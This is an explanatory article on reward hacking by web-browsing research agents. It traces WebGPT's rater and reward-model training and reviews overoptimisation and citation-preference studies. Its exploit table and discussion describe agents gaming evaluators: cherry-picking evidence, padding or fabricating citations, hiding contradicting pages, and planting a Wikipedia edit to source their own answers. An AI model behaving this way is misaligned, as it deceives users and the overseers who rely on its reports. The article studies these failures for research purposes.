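# Reward hacking by browsing agents: learning to look well sourced without being accurate

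## How a browsing agent is trained on human preferences

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web, opens pages and writes an answer from what it found, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all offer this kind of search. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) that every major provider now also has a "deep research" mode, which produces long reports with inline citations. Developers cannot check every answer for accuracy, so they have people or other models compare or score answers, and they train the agent towards whatever scores well. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality of the answers does not. A browsing agent could do this by writing authoritative-sounding passages, adding citations that contribute nothing, or presenting evidence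 from only one side.

It is easier to tell whether browsing agents write answers that look well sourced without being accurate than whether training on human judgements makes them do so. An agent could also pick up the habit from its pretraining text, the human examples it imitates or the ranking of the search engine it uses.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, December 2021) states the problem and describes an OpenAI prototype of the same name. The researchers trained GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model, to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The system is long obsolete, but the paper describes the raters' procedure step by step, so it shows how the parts of the training fit together.

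### One episode

Each question starts an episode. The model receives text containing the question, the part of the current page at the cursor and a summary of its past actions. It must reply with one command from a short list. *Search* sends a query to Microsoft's Bing and returns a page of results. Other commands open a link, find a string on the page, scroll, go back or return to the top. The environment carries out the command, writes a new summary and prompts the model again from scratch, so the summary is the model's only memory.

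WebGPT collected references with the *Quote* command. The model typed out an extract from the current page, and if the text appeared there, the environment saved it with the page's title and domain name. WebGPT therefore could not add an invented quotation to its references, though it could still garble a real one when it wrote the answer.

Browsing stops when the model issues an end command, uses up its actions (100 in the main evaluations) or fills the space for quotes. The model then gets the question and the saved quotes, and writes an answer with bracketed numbers that point to the quotes. For a question about why certain words count as "bad", the largest model saved five quotes from three pages, one each from Vermont Public Radio, the University of Virginia's news site and the language-learning company Babbel. Its answer cites only two of the quotes, both from the Vermont Public Radio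 page.

Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Nakano and colleagues removed Reddit and Quora from the search results so that the model could not copy answers from those sites.

### What the raters did

OpenAI collected its human data from 56 contractors, five of whom supplied about half of it. They recorded around 6,000 demonstrations, in which they answered questions using the same browser and mostly the same commands as the model. They also made around 21,500 comparisons between two answers to the same question, each of which took roughly ten minutes.

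To compare two answers, the rater read the first answer and its quotes, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, and marked how relevant each claim was and how well the sources supported it. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on several scales, such as coherence and the amount of unsupported information. The rater then gave a single verdict on overall usefulness. The instructions ranked the criteria for that verdict and put unsupported information first, ahead even of whether the answer addressed the core question.

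Training never directly measures whether a claim is true. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether each claim was supported by a reliable reference or common knowledge. They did not require raters to research the facts independently, which they thought would be difficult and subjective. In its post on WebGPT, OpenAI said it made the model cite sources because people can check a claim against a source far more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can research whether it is true. A separate group of contractors, who compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular Reddit answers, were told to look up doubtful claims with a search engine, but their ratings were used only to evaluate the finished system.

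Training used only the final verdict, not the trust ratings or the claim-by-claim marks, and the researchers merged "much better" with "better". For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final verdict on nine tasks out of ten. The researchers also tried having their model predict some of the other ratings, but this brought no significant gain in accuracy. A rater's doubts about a source could therefore influence training only if they changed the verdict.

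The verdicts were also noisy. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, counting a neutral verdict paired with a definite one as half an agreement. The researchers agreed with the raters 74% of the time. Neither figure separates disagreements about accuracy from differences in taste.

### From verdicts to a score

OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate the commands people had issued in the demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues call this behaviour cloning, and the resulting model is the starting point for all the later steps.

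The comparisons went into a reward model. OpenAI altered a copy of the imitation model so that it outputs one number instead of text, and trained it to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. If the reward model gives answers $A$ and $B$ the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

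When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Only the difference between scores matters. During training, each comparison slightly raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and a tie brings the two scores closer together.

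The reward model's input is the question, the saved quotes and the answer. It does not include the search results that the agent passed over or the paragraphs next to the quoted one. If the agent opens a page that contradicts its answer and saves nothing from it, the omission cannot affect the score.

OpenAI then optimised against this score in two ways. The simpler method, best-of-n, samples $n$ answers, each with its own browsing, and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 and 64 samples. Best-of-n selects answers without training the model, but it still favours whatever the reward model scores highly.

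The other way is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring episodes become more likely. Each episode is scored at the end, and the score applies to everything the model did, including which pages it opened and which passages it quoted. To get more out of each round of browsing, OpenAI had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes after every full episode.

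Too much optimisation of either kind can exploit the reward model's errors, so researchers track how far the optimised model $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The usual measure is the KL divergence, whose unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $y$ is an output of the optimised model. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and grows as the optimised model produces outputs that the original would rarely have produced. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses to compare the two methods. Best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats from the imitation model, and a distance of 10 nats would take around 60,000 samples per question. Reinforcement learning routinely reaches that distance. OpenAI stopped training its largest WebGPT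 model at roughly 12 nats per episode.

To hold the model back during reinforcement learning, OpenAI subtracted a KL penalty from the reward:

$$R = r - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_0(y_t)}, \qquad \beta = 0.02$$

The sum runs over the tokens $y_t$, the small pieces of text that the model emits one at a time. At 12 nats the penalty averages only about a quarter of a point, so it restrained the model only weakly, and the researchers relied partly on stopping training early. The penalty also does not measure accuracy, so a drift towards better sourcing incurs the same penalty as an equally large drift towards sourcing that merely looks better.

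### When a rising score counts as hacking

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for a quality that is impractical to measure directly. In WebGPT, the reward model is a proxy for the raters' verdicts, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answer. An agent can exploit either the reward model's mistakes about the raters or the raters' own mistakes, and a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would prevent only the first.

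*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected value can never lower the expected true reward. In everyday use, reward hacking covers any case in which the proxy reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure stays flat or falls. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter test, under which the optimised model must have a lower true reward than the model it started from.

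The everyday meaning of reward hacking and the stricter test can give different results. Suppose the imitation model answers accurately 60 times in 100. Light optimisation raises this to 66, and heavier optimisation raises the score further while accuracy falls to 63. The drop from 66 to 63 is reward hacking in the everyday sense, but not by the test in *Correlated Proxies*, because 63 is still higher than 60. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a browsing agent is better than its starting point, even though the last rounds of optimisation made it less accurate.

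### Four properties of a sourced claim

The terms "accurate" and "well sourced" are too broad here because a citation can be wrong in several independent ways. Suppose an agent writes that a supplement shortens colds by two days and cites a clinical trial.

Suppose an agent claims that a supplement shortens colds by two days and cites a trial. The citation *exists* if the trial is real. It *supports* the claim if the trial reports a reduction of two days. It *represents the evidence fairly* if other trials agree, or if the answer mentions those that don't. An agent that found nine trials with no effect and cited only a tenth that reported one has cherry-picked. The claim is *true* if the supplement does shorten colds by two days, whatever anyone has published. An agent can therefore fabricate a citation for a true claim, or summarize poor evidence fairly and still be wrong.

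Whether a cited page exists is the easiest of these to check by machine. Rao and colleagues count a web address as hallucinated if it fails to load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, has no copy. The archive is incomplete, so the test can wrongly count a real page as hallucinated if it was never saved.

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading only the cited page. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), whose framework many later evaluations adopt, tells annotators to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. A supported claim can therefore be false, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) explicitly lists the case of a wrong answer with a correct citation to a document that is itself wrong. WebGPT gave an answer of this sort to a question about dreams and wishes. It said that the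 power of thought can make a wish come true, an error that Nakano and colleagues traced to an unreliable source.

The field's vocabulary blurs the difference between accuracy and support. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) reports "factual accuracy" for 14 recent models, but its judge compares each claim with the page it cites, so the score measures whether the page supports the claim.

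*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two standard measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. In one of the paper's examples, eight citations fully support all three sentences of an answer, so recall is 100%, but only three of the citations help to support their sentence and the other five are padding, so precision is 37.5%. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence on cycling may cite one page for heart health and another for cholesterol.

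WebGPT's training seems to have covered these properties unevenly. The browser enforced existence by saving only text found on a page. Raters checked support, at least on the tasks where they filled in the whole form. They had little besides the trust rating and their general knowledge to judge fairness and truth, and this is where Nakano and colleagues saw a risk of cherry-picking.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from the same period. Its software also forced quotations to match the source word for word, and raters judged whether answers were plausible and whether the quotes supported them. Unlike in WebGPT, these two judgements were used in training, alongside the comparisons.

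### How current research agents differ

Today's agents are often trained with a judge, a language model that scores answers, in place of the human raters WebGPT used. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on two kinds of browsing tasks. Some have a known correct answer, while more open-ended ones come with a rubric, a list of grading criteria. Another model grades both kinds.

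Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, published such a method in full, for an open research agent with 8 billion parameters. Each question $x$ has rubric items $r_k$ with weights $w_k$. The judge gives the answer $y$ a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item, and the score is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \mathrm{Judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

An invented rubric might give a weight of 3 to reporting the main trial, 2 to explaining its limits and −2 to copying passages wholesale. An answer that reports the trial, half explains the limits and copies nothing earns (3 + 1)/5 = 0.8. The same answer with copied passages earns 0.4. Negative items like this one can penalise reward hacking. Shao and colleagues give verbatim copying as an example, because a copied sentence almost certainly matches its source and so raises citation precision. In their system, a language model therefore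 reads batches of answers during training and writes new rubric items, some of which penalise tricks that have just appeared. Separate rewards cover formatting, searching and citations.

Shao and colleagues argue that concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases than a request for an overall verdict. That seems plausible, and a rubric item is certainly easier to inspect than a rater's general impression. The rubric score is still a proxy reward, though. In *DR Tulu*, a language model writes the rubric after searching the web for the question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instead starts by arranging evidence in a tree, then derives both the question and its rubric from it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics on people's preferences between reports, so raters still influence the agent indirectly.

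The number of sources to check has also grown. Among 2025 products, Rao and colleagues counted 41 web addresses per query for OpenAI's deep research agent and 113 for Google's, compared with 3 to 24 for ordinary models with search. Reports from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's assistant for scientific literature, are 1,500 to 4,000 words long and have a median of 74 to 78 in-text citations in the two samples in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). A WebGPT rater spent about ten minutes on two answers with a handful of quotes each. At one minute per source, just checking whether 113 sources support the claims in a single report would take nearly two hours.

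## Why a preference score and accuracy can come apart

Nakano and colleagues, who developed WebGPT, wrote that their procedure gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence. A rater who reads three genuine quotes in favour of a claim will mark it as supported, without knowing that a fourth page contradicts it. The researchers expected this to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions. They suggested debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides of a claim, as a possible remedy.

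The WebGPT researchers also saw early signs of this, because the model usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. In a small experiment, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For example, the neutral question about sunflowers is whether they track the sun across the sky, and the affirming one is how they are able to. Affirming questions seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, but the phrasing had no clear effect on whether the answers endorsed the false belief. All three models rejected these beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models did so more. With only 60 questions, the researchers drew no firm conclusions. All three models also used best-of-n, so the experiment can't show whether selection by the reward model made them more likely to accept a question's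 assumptions.

Nakano and colleagues also warned about agents that can change the web as well as read it. If WebGPT could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, the model could stumble on the trick during reinforcement learning, and if the answer scored well, training would probably make the trick more common. Raters would find a real page that supported the claim on a site they trust, and only the edit history would reveal the trick. Nakano and colleagues considered the risk from WebGPT itself very low because it could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, but an agent that can post text doesn't have those limits.

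Nakano and colleagues also give a good reply to the cherry-picking worry. Raters judge accuracy better with references, they argue, because support is easier to check than truth. References also limit which false claims can win, since the agent has to find a page that backs a claim rather than just make it sound right, and many false claims have no such page. Popular misconceptions usually do, though, so an agent can still win with a false answer by cherry-picking. Nakano and colleagues inferred the benefit of references from the nature of the task and did not measure it by training a second agent whose raters saw none. They also cautioned that citations make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on the answers too much.

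### What an agent could exploit

An evaluator who skips a check can't penalise an answer that would have failed it. Each exploit below depends on a different missing check.

| Exploit | Example | Check the evaluator skips |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Citing the one trial in ten that found an effect | Searching for evidence against the claim |
| Authoritative-looking source | Citing a lobby group with an official-sounding name | Finding out who wrote the page and what it rests on |
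| Citation padding | Attaching five citations to a sentence that one of them supports | Testing each citation separately |
| Accepting the question's premise | Explaining why carrots let people see in the dark | Asking whether the premise is true |
| Source that says less than the claim | Citing a study of mice for a claim about people | Comparing the passage with the exact wording of the claim |
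| Fabricated citation | Giving a plausible title and year for a paper nobody wrote | Looking up the reference |
| Search that was never made | Stating that no later trials exist without looking for any | Comparing the answer with the agent's search log |

Some of these checks take much more work than others. A program can look up a reference in seconds, and anyone with the page open can compare a passage with a claim, but searching for contrary evidence means redoing part of the agent's research. A developer who adds only the easy checks therefore does little about cherry-picking and false premises. For example, WebGPT's browser ruled out invented quotations in the reference list but could not prevent a biased selection of real ones.

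Citations can be easy to check, but that only helps if the evaluator checks them. As Naboulsi points out in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. The same is true for a language model judge that receives the answer without the cited pages or the search log.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

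Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this kind of blind spot mathematically. One of their motivating cases is ChatGPT with browsing, where users give a thumbs up or down without seeing the pages the model read. In their model, the agent sees everything that happens, which they write as a sequence $s$. The rater sees only an observation $o(s)$, such as the finished answer, and forms a belief $B$ about what probably happened. The rater then scores the work at its expected value under that belief:

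$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $G(s')$ is the true value of each possible course of events $s'$. Standard training on the rater's comparisons maximises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$, but the developer wants a high average of $G$.

A rater can prefer a worse answer when the agent hides evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent finds a page that contradicts its answer. If it mentions the page, the rater correctly values the hedged answer at 6 points. If it leaves the page out, the rater sees a confident answer, which is worth 10 points if there is no contrary evidence and 0 if the agent hid some. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance that nothing is missing will value the confident answer at 8, so the agent gains 2 points by leaving the page out, even though its answer is worth 0. A rater who put that chance below 60% would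 prefer the hedged answer.

Lang and colleagues prove that when training of this kind settles on behaviour that is not truly the best available, the agent must be making its work look better than it is (deceptive inflation), sacrificing some real quality to make a good impression (overjustification), or both. Leaving out the contrary page is deceptive inflation. Citation padding could be overjustification if the extra citations waste the reader's time but reassure a rater who would otherwise have undervalued a good answer.

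The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a fixed link between what happens and what the rater sees, and a rater who doesn't know exactly how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know would correct for the missing pages, and the gap would disappear, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

### How selection alone can favour a one-sided answer

Best-of-n can favour misleading answers even if the agent has learned nothing about its evaluator. Suppose a question rests on a false premise, and a search finds ten relevant passages, three that back the premise and seven that contradict it. Each answer quotes three of them at random. Only one of the 120 possible selections consists entirely of passages that back the premise, so a single answer has a 1/120 chance, or about 0.8%, of quoting no contradicting passage.

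Now sample 64 independent answers. The chance that at least one of them is completely one-sided is

$$1 - \left(\frac{119}{120}\right)^{64} \approx 0.41$$

If the evaluator ranks that answer highest whenever it appears, best-of-64 returns it 41% of the time, best-of-16 returns it 13% of the time, and best-of-4 returns it 3% of the time. Every quotation is real and supports the sentence it is attached to, so the fault is entirely in the selection.

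This result depends mostly on the assumption about how the evaluator ranks answers. An evaluator might well prefer the one-sided answer, since its sources all agree and it needs no awkward qualifications. But if the evaluator is indifferent to one-sidedness, the rate of one-sided answers stays at 0.8% however many answers the developer samples, and if it penalises one-sidedness, more sampling lowers the rate. An evaluator that picks the one-sided answer half the time it appears among the samples would return it about 21% of the time.

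The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. If all 64 answers used the same three quotes, extra samples would add no risk. WebGPT browsed afresh for each sample, but one model using one search engine will often find the same pages, so the real figure would probably be lower than the formula gives. Assuming that passages are chosen at random could instead make the figure too low, because a query that repeats a false premise may bring up pages that agree with it. With four misleading passages among the ten instead of three, the 41% becomes 89%.

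Best-of-n is also limited because it can raise the probability of any particular answer by a factor of at most $n$. If the agent tries a trick once in a million attempts, best-of-64 can return it at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common in the next round of samples, where training can reinforce it again. The Wikipedia example is therefore mainly a worry about reinforcement learning.

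### How true quality rises and then falls

The reward model adds errors of its own. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of increasing optimisation against an imperfect reward model. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

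The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how much the reward model's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to best-of-1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to best-of-60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score that optimisation could reach.

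They explain the shape by two kinds of error, the first of which is noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of real quality on average, so noise weakens the gain but never reverses it. They attribute the downturn mainly to the second kind of error, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. They give the example of length. Longer answers may be better throughout the training comparisons, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores for length past the point where it helps. The number of citations could work the same way. If answers with three citations usually beat answers with none, a reward model might also favour answers with fifteen, even though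 its training data included no ratings of such answers.

WebGPT's largest reinforcement-learning run stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the starting model, nearly four times the figure for best-of-64, which was about 3.2. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so this gap does not mean the run was four times as overoptimised. They warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike.

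Best-of-64 had probably not reached the point where raters' preference for the answers starts to fall. Nakano and colleagues checked this with a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, which was a good predictor of raters' preferences for up to 64 samples. They expected its predictions to become too optimistic at some larger number.

The problems above come from the reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer. Cherry-picking can also exploit the raters' own mistakes, which Gao and colleagues say their experiments don't capture. If raters prefer one-sided answers, their approval could keep rising while accuracy drops, so a developer watching for a fall in approval could miss the problem.

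Collecting more comparisons does not solve this either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}$$

Once $K$ passes roughly $\ln M$, further optimisation has no more information to use and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. The researchers tested the effect of $M$, the number of comparisons, by varying it between 600 and 300,000. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of raters, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples. The peak gain followed the formula closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy models. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.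 The stand-in rater defines true quality here too, so the extra comparisons improve agreement with that rater but not necessarily accuracy.

Some developers avoid a separate reward model by training the language model directly on the preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. It also found that smaller models and models kept closer to their starting point relied more on simple features such as length.

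### Explanations that need no gaming

An agent can also give badly sourced answers for reasons unrelated to pleasing an evaluator, the simplest being that it lacks the information to answer correctly. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives references to non-existent articles as an example of the false information that models produce. It argues that even an ideal model will invent some facts if its probabilities match how often things occur in its training text.

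*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument and relates the error rate to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it failed to learn. The same may be true of the details of an obscure paper.

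Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive post-training because of scoring rules. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because when a search fails, guessing still scores better on average than admitting uncertainty.

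*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a stated level of confidence. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average.

Rewarded guessing and reward hacking overlap, since in both cases the model does what raises its score. They differ in whether false answers are themselves rewarded. On a benchmark with known answers, a wrong guess earns nothing, so guessing raises the score only because some guesses are right. If an evaluator never looks up references, a model can earn full marks even when every citation is fabricated.

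These explanations predict different patterns of error. If errors come from missing knowledge, they should be most common where facts are rare or hard to find, and better search should remove many of them. If scoring rules reward guessing, errors should be most common where the model is unsure, and giving credit for abstaining should reduce them. If agents exploit their evaluators, errors should become more common with further optimisation, occur mostly in what the evaluator doesn't check, and change when the checks change. They should also occur when the agent already has the right evidence, as when it opens a page that contradicts its answer and doesn't mention it. Even then, the agent may have misread the page or copied a habit from its training text.

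Naboulsi's study tries to separate inability from incentive using three sets of questions, which ask for well-known sources, real but obscure sources, and sources that don't exist. A model is unlikely to remember the obscure sources and can't remember the non-existent ones, so if inability alone explains fabrication, the model should fabricate at similar rates for both. A difference would suggest that incentives matter, but it would not show which incentive, since rewards for guessing could also cause the difference. Naboulsi also raises instruction-following as an explanation, because a model that has learned to do what people ask may produce something that looks like a citation when a user asks for one.

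Naboulsi concludes that proving the reward is the cause would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. For example, researchers could train two copies of a browsing agent with the same data and search engine, one with an evaluator that looks for contrary evidence and the other with an evaluator that does not.

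## What raters and judges reward in a cited answer

Citation padding works only if evaluators like extra citations, and cherry-picking works only if they overlook missing evidence. Researchers have mostly studied whether evaluators like extra citations, by comparing the answers that people or judges chose with the ones they rejected. In these studies, citations are associated with whether an answer is chosen, but the results conflict on whether more citations help.

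### Votes from the public

Search Arena is a public website where people put a question to two anonymous search models and vote on the answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) released 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from seven weeks in spring 2025. The data cover 13 models from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI, and 11,650 users from 136 countries. Users could click through to check the citations before voting. Only about a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or help with a problem.

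To find out which features go with winning, the researchers used a regression built on the same formula as WebGPT's reward model, except that each model gets a score rather than each answer:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \beta_k \Delta_k\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, $\Delta_k$ is the normalised difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and $\beta_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with votes. The formula accounts for each model's strength, so a positive $\beta_k$ for citations can't arise merely because better models cite more.

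The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209, which means that between two equally strong models, an answer one unit ahead on the normalised scale should win about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient of 0.334, for which the equivalent win rate is about 58%. The effect of citations was largest when users asked for analysis and was not significant when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging.

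Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. They took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded over 20,000 cited pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims and labelled each cited page as supporting its claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with votes almost as strongly as the number of supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

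This is the most direct evidence that citation padding could win votes, but it is weaker than it looks. An answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, and the researchers don't say that these estimates control for answer length. Users may therefore have been rewarding longer, fuller answers that happened to contain some irrelevant citations. The "irrelevant" label also covered some near misses, such as claims that went slightly beyond their source, which even a careful reader might forgive. If contradicting citations were rare in this small sample, the regression could easily have missed a real penalty for them. Miroyan and colleagues describe the whole analysis as correlational and call for controlled experiments.

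The type of source mattered less than the number of citations. With the citation count held constant, technical sites such as Stack Overflow had a coefficient of 0.073, community sites and blogs 0.061, social media 0.057, and Wikipedia −0.071. This complicates the idea that raters reward authority, since an agent trying to please these users would cite Reddit over Wikipedia.

Some of these preferences were probably reasonable. Comparisons of technology products were the largest topic among the English prompts, at 22%, and a forum can be a good place to learn how a product works. When Miroyan and colleagues read rejected answers that cited Wikipedia, they found that the articles were often too broad for the question or that the user needed current information. One user who asked about sports news preferred an answer that cited a news outlet's sports pages. The categories also describe only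 where a passage came from and don't measure how authoritative it sounds. They are crude, too, because any site with "blog" in its address counts as a community site.

A model doesn't need many citations to do well. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cited fewer sources than comparable models without reasoning but generally won more votes. Perplexity's Sonar Pro did win more often when set to retrieve more material, at 63.9% compared with 57.6% at its medium setting. That comparison holds the model constant, but the larger setting also gave the model more information to work with and produced longer answers, so the extra citations may not explain the higher win rate.

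### Votes from researchers

Researchers seem to want fewer citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) took most of the data for *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* from the platform described in *SciArena* (2025), where researchers submit questions about the scientific literature and vote on paired answers. They kept 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and one clearly won, covering 102 researchers and 23 models. They added 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, in which 31 PhD-level annotators chose between answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

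Hou and colleagues measured the number of citations separately from their diversity, which they defined as

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites one paper six times has a diversity of 0, while an answer that cites six papers once each has a diversity of about 2.6. Both have a citation count of 6.

The regression estimates how much an answer's chance of winning changes when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The other features include the answer's length and how much of its content is missing from the rival answer. The regression also controls for differences between models, subjects and types of question.

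On SciArena, greater diversity raised the chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.5), while a higher count lowered it by 3.5 points (−5.3 to −1.8). The effects on ResearchQA were in the same directions but larger, at +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for count, though the effect of count was only just significant. ResearchQA answers have numbered citations and a reference list, and annotators penalised mismatches between the two. A one-standard-deviation rise in mismatches lowered the chance of winning by 10.1 points. A citation number with no entry in the list can be a sign of fabrication, and the annotators apparently did check for this.

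### Why the two studies disagree

The studies may conflict partly because they counted different things. If diversity stays fixed, an answer can gain citations mainly by citing the same sources again, so the penalty that Hou and colleagues found is largely a penalty for repetition. Search Arena's measure doesn't separate new sources from repeated ones. In the SciArena regression, an answer that cites six additional papers would gain from diversity and lose from count, and the net effect could be positive. Both groups may therefore like a range of sources, while researchers may dislike seeing the same one cited repeatedly.

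Length is another likely reason, because the regression for researchers controls for it and the Search Arena coefficient may not. In ResearchQA, longer answers had a 21.4-point advantage per standard deviation. If longer answers there also had more citations, omitting length from the regression could have made the citation count look like an advantage. This explanation is weaker for SciArena, where researchers showed no significant preference for longer answers.

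Expertise could matter too, since people who read papers for a living know how little a citation can prove. But neither study showed the same answers to both researchers and the public, so this is a guess. Access to the sources explains less of the difference, because both groups could open them. Raters who can open a source also may not do so, and Hou and colleagues warn that even experts may judge citations by lazy rules of thumb.

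The type of question doesn't seem to explain why Search Arena and SciArena got different results, and may even predict the opposite difference. Search Arena users rewarded citations most in requests for analysis, which are more like research questions than requests for debugging help are. A more promising explanation is how the models searched. SciArena gave both models in a pair the same documents, so extra citations couldn't be a sign of a better search. Each Search Arena model did its own searching, so a longer list of sources may have meant that it had found more.

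The differences in counting and controls could explain much of the conflict, even if researchers and the public judge answers alike. It is too early to conclude that experts aren't fooled by padding, especially as Hou and colleagues didn't check whether the citations supported the claims.

### Judges that cannot open the sources

Many current agents learn from a judge model rather than from people, so the judge's preferences affect them more directly. Hou and colleagues had four open models judge the same pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general models, while Skywork Critic is a reward model that gives its verdict as text. The prompt asked the models to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and appropriate use of citations, but the models couldn't open the sources. The table gives the results for SciArena in percentage points per standard deviation,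 and "n.s." marks effects that were not significant.

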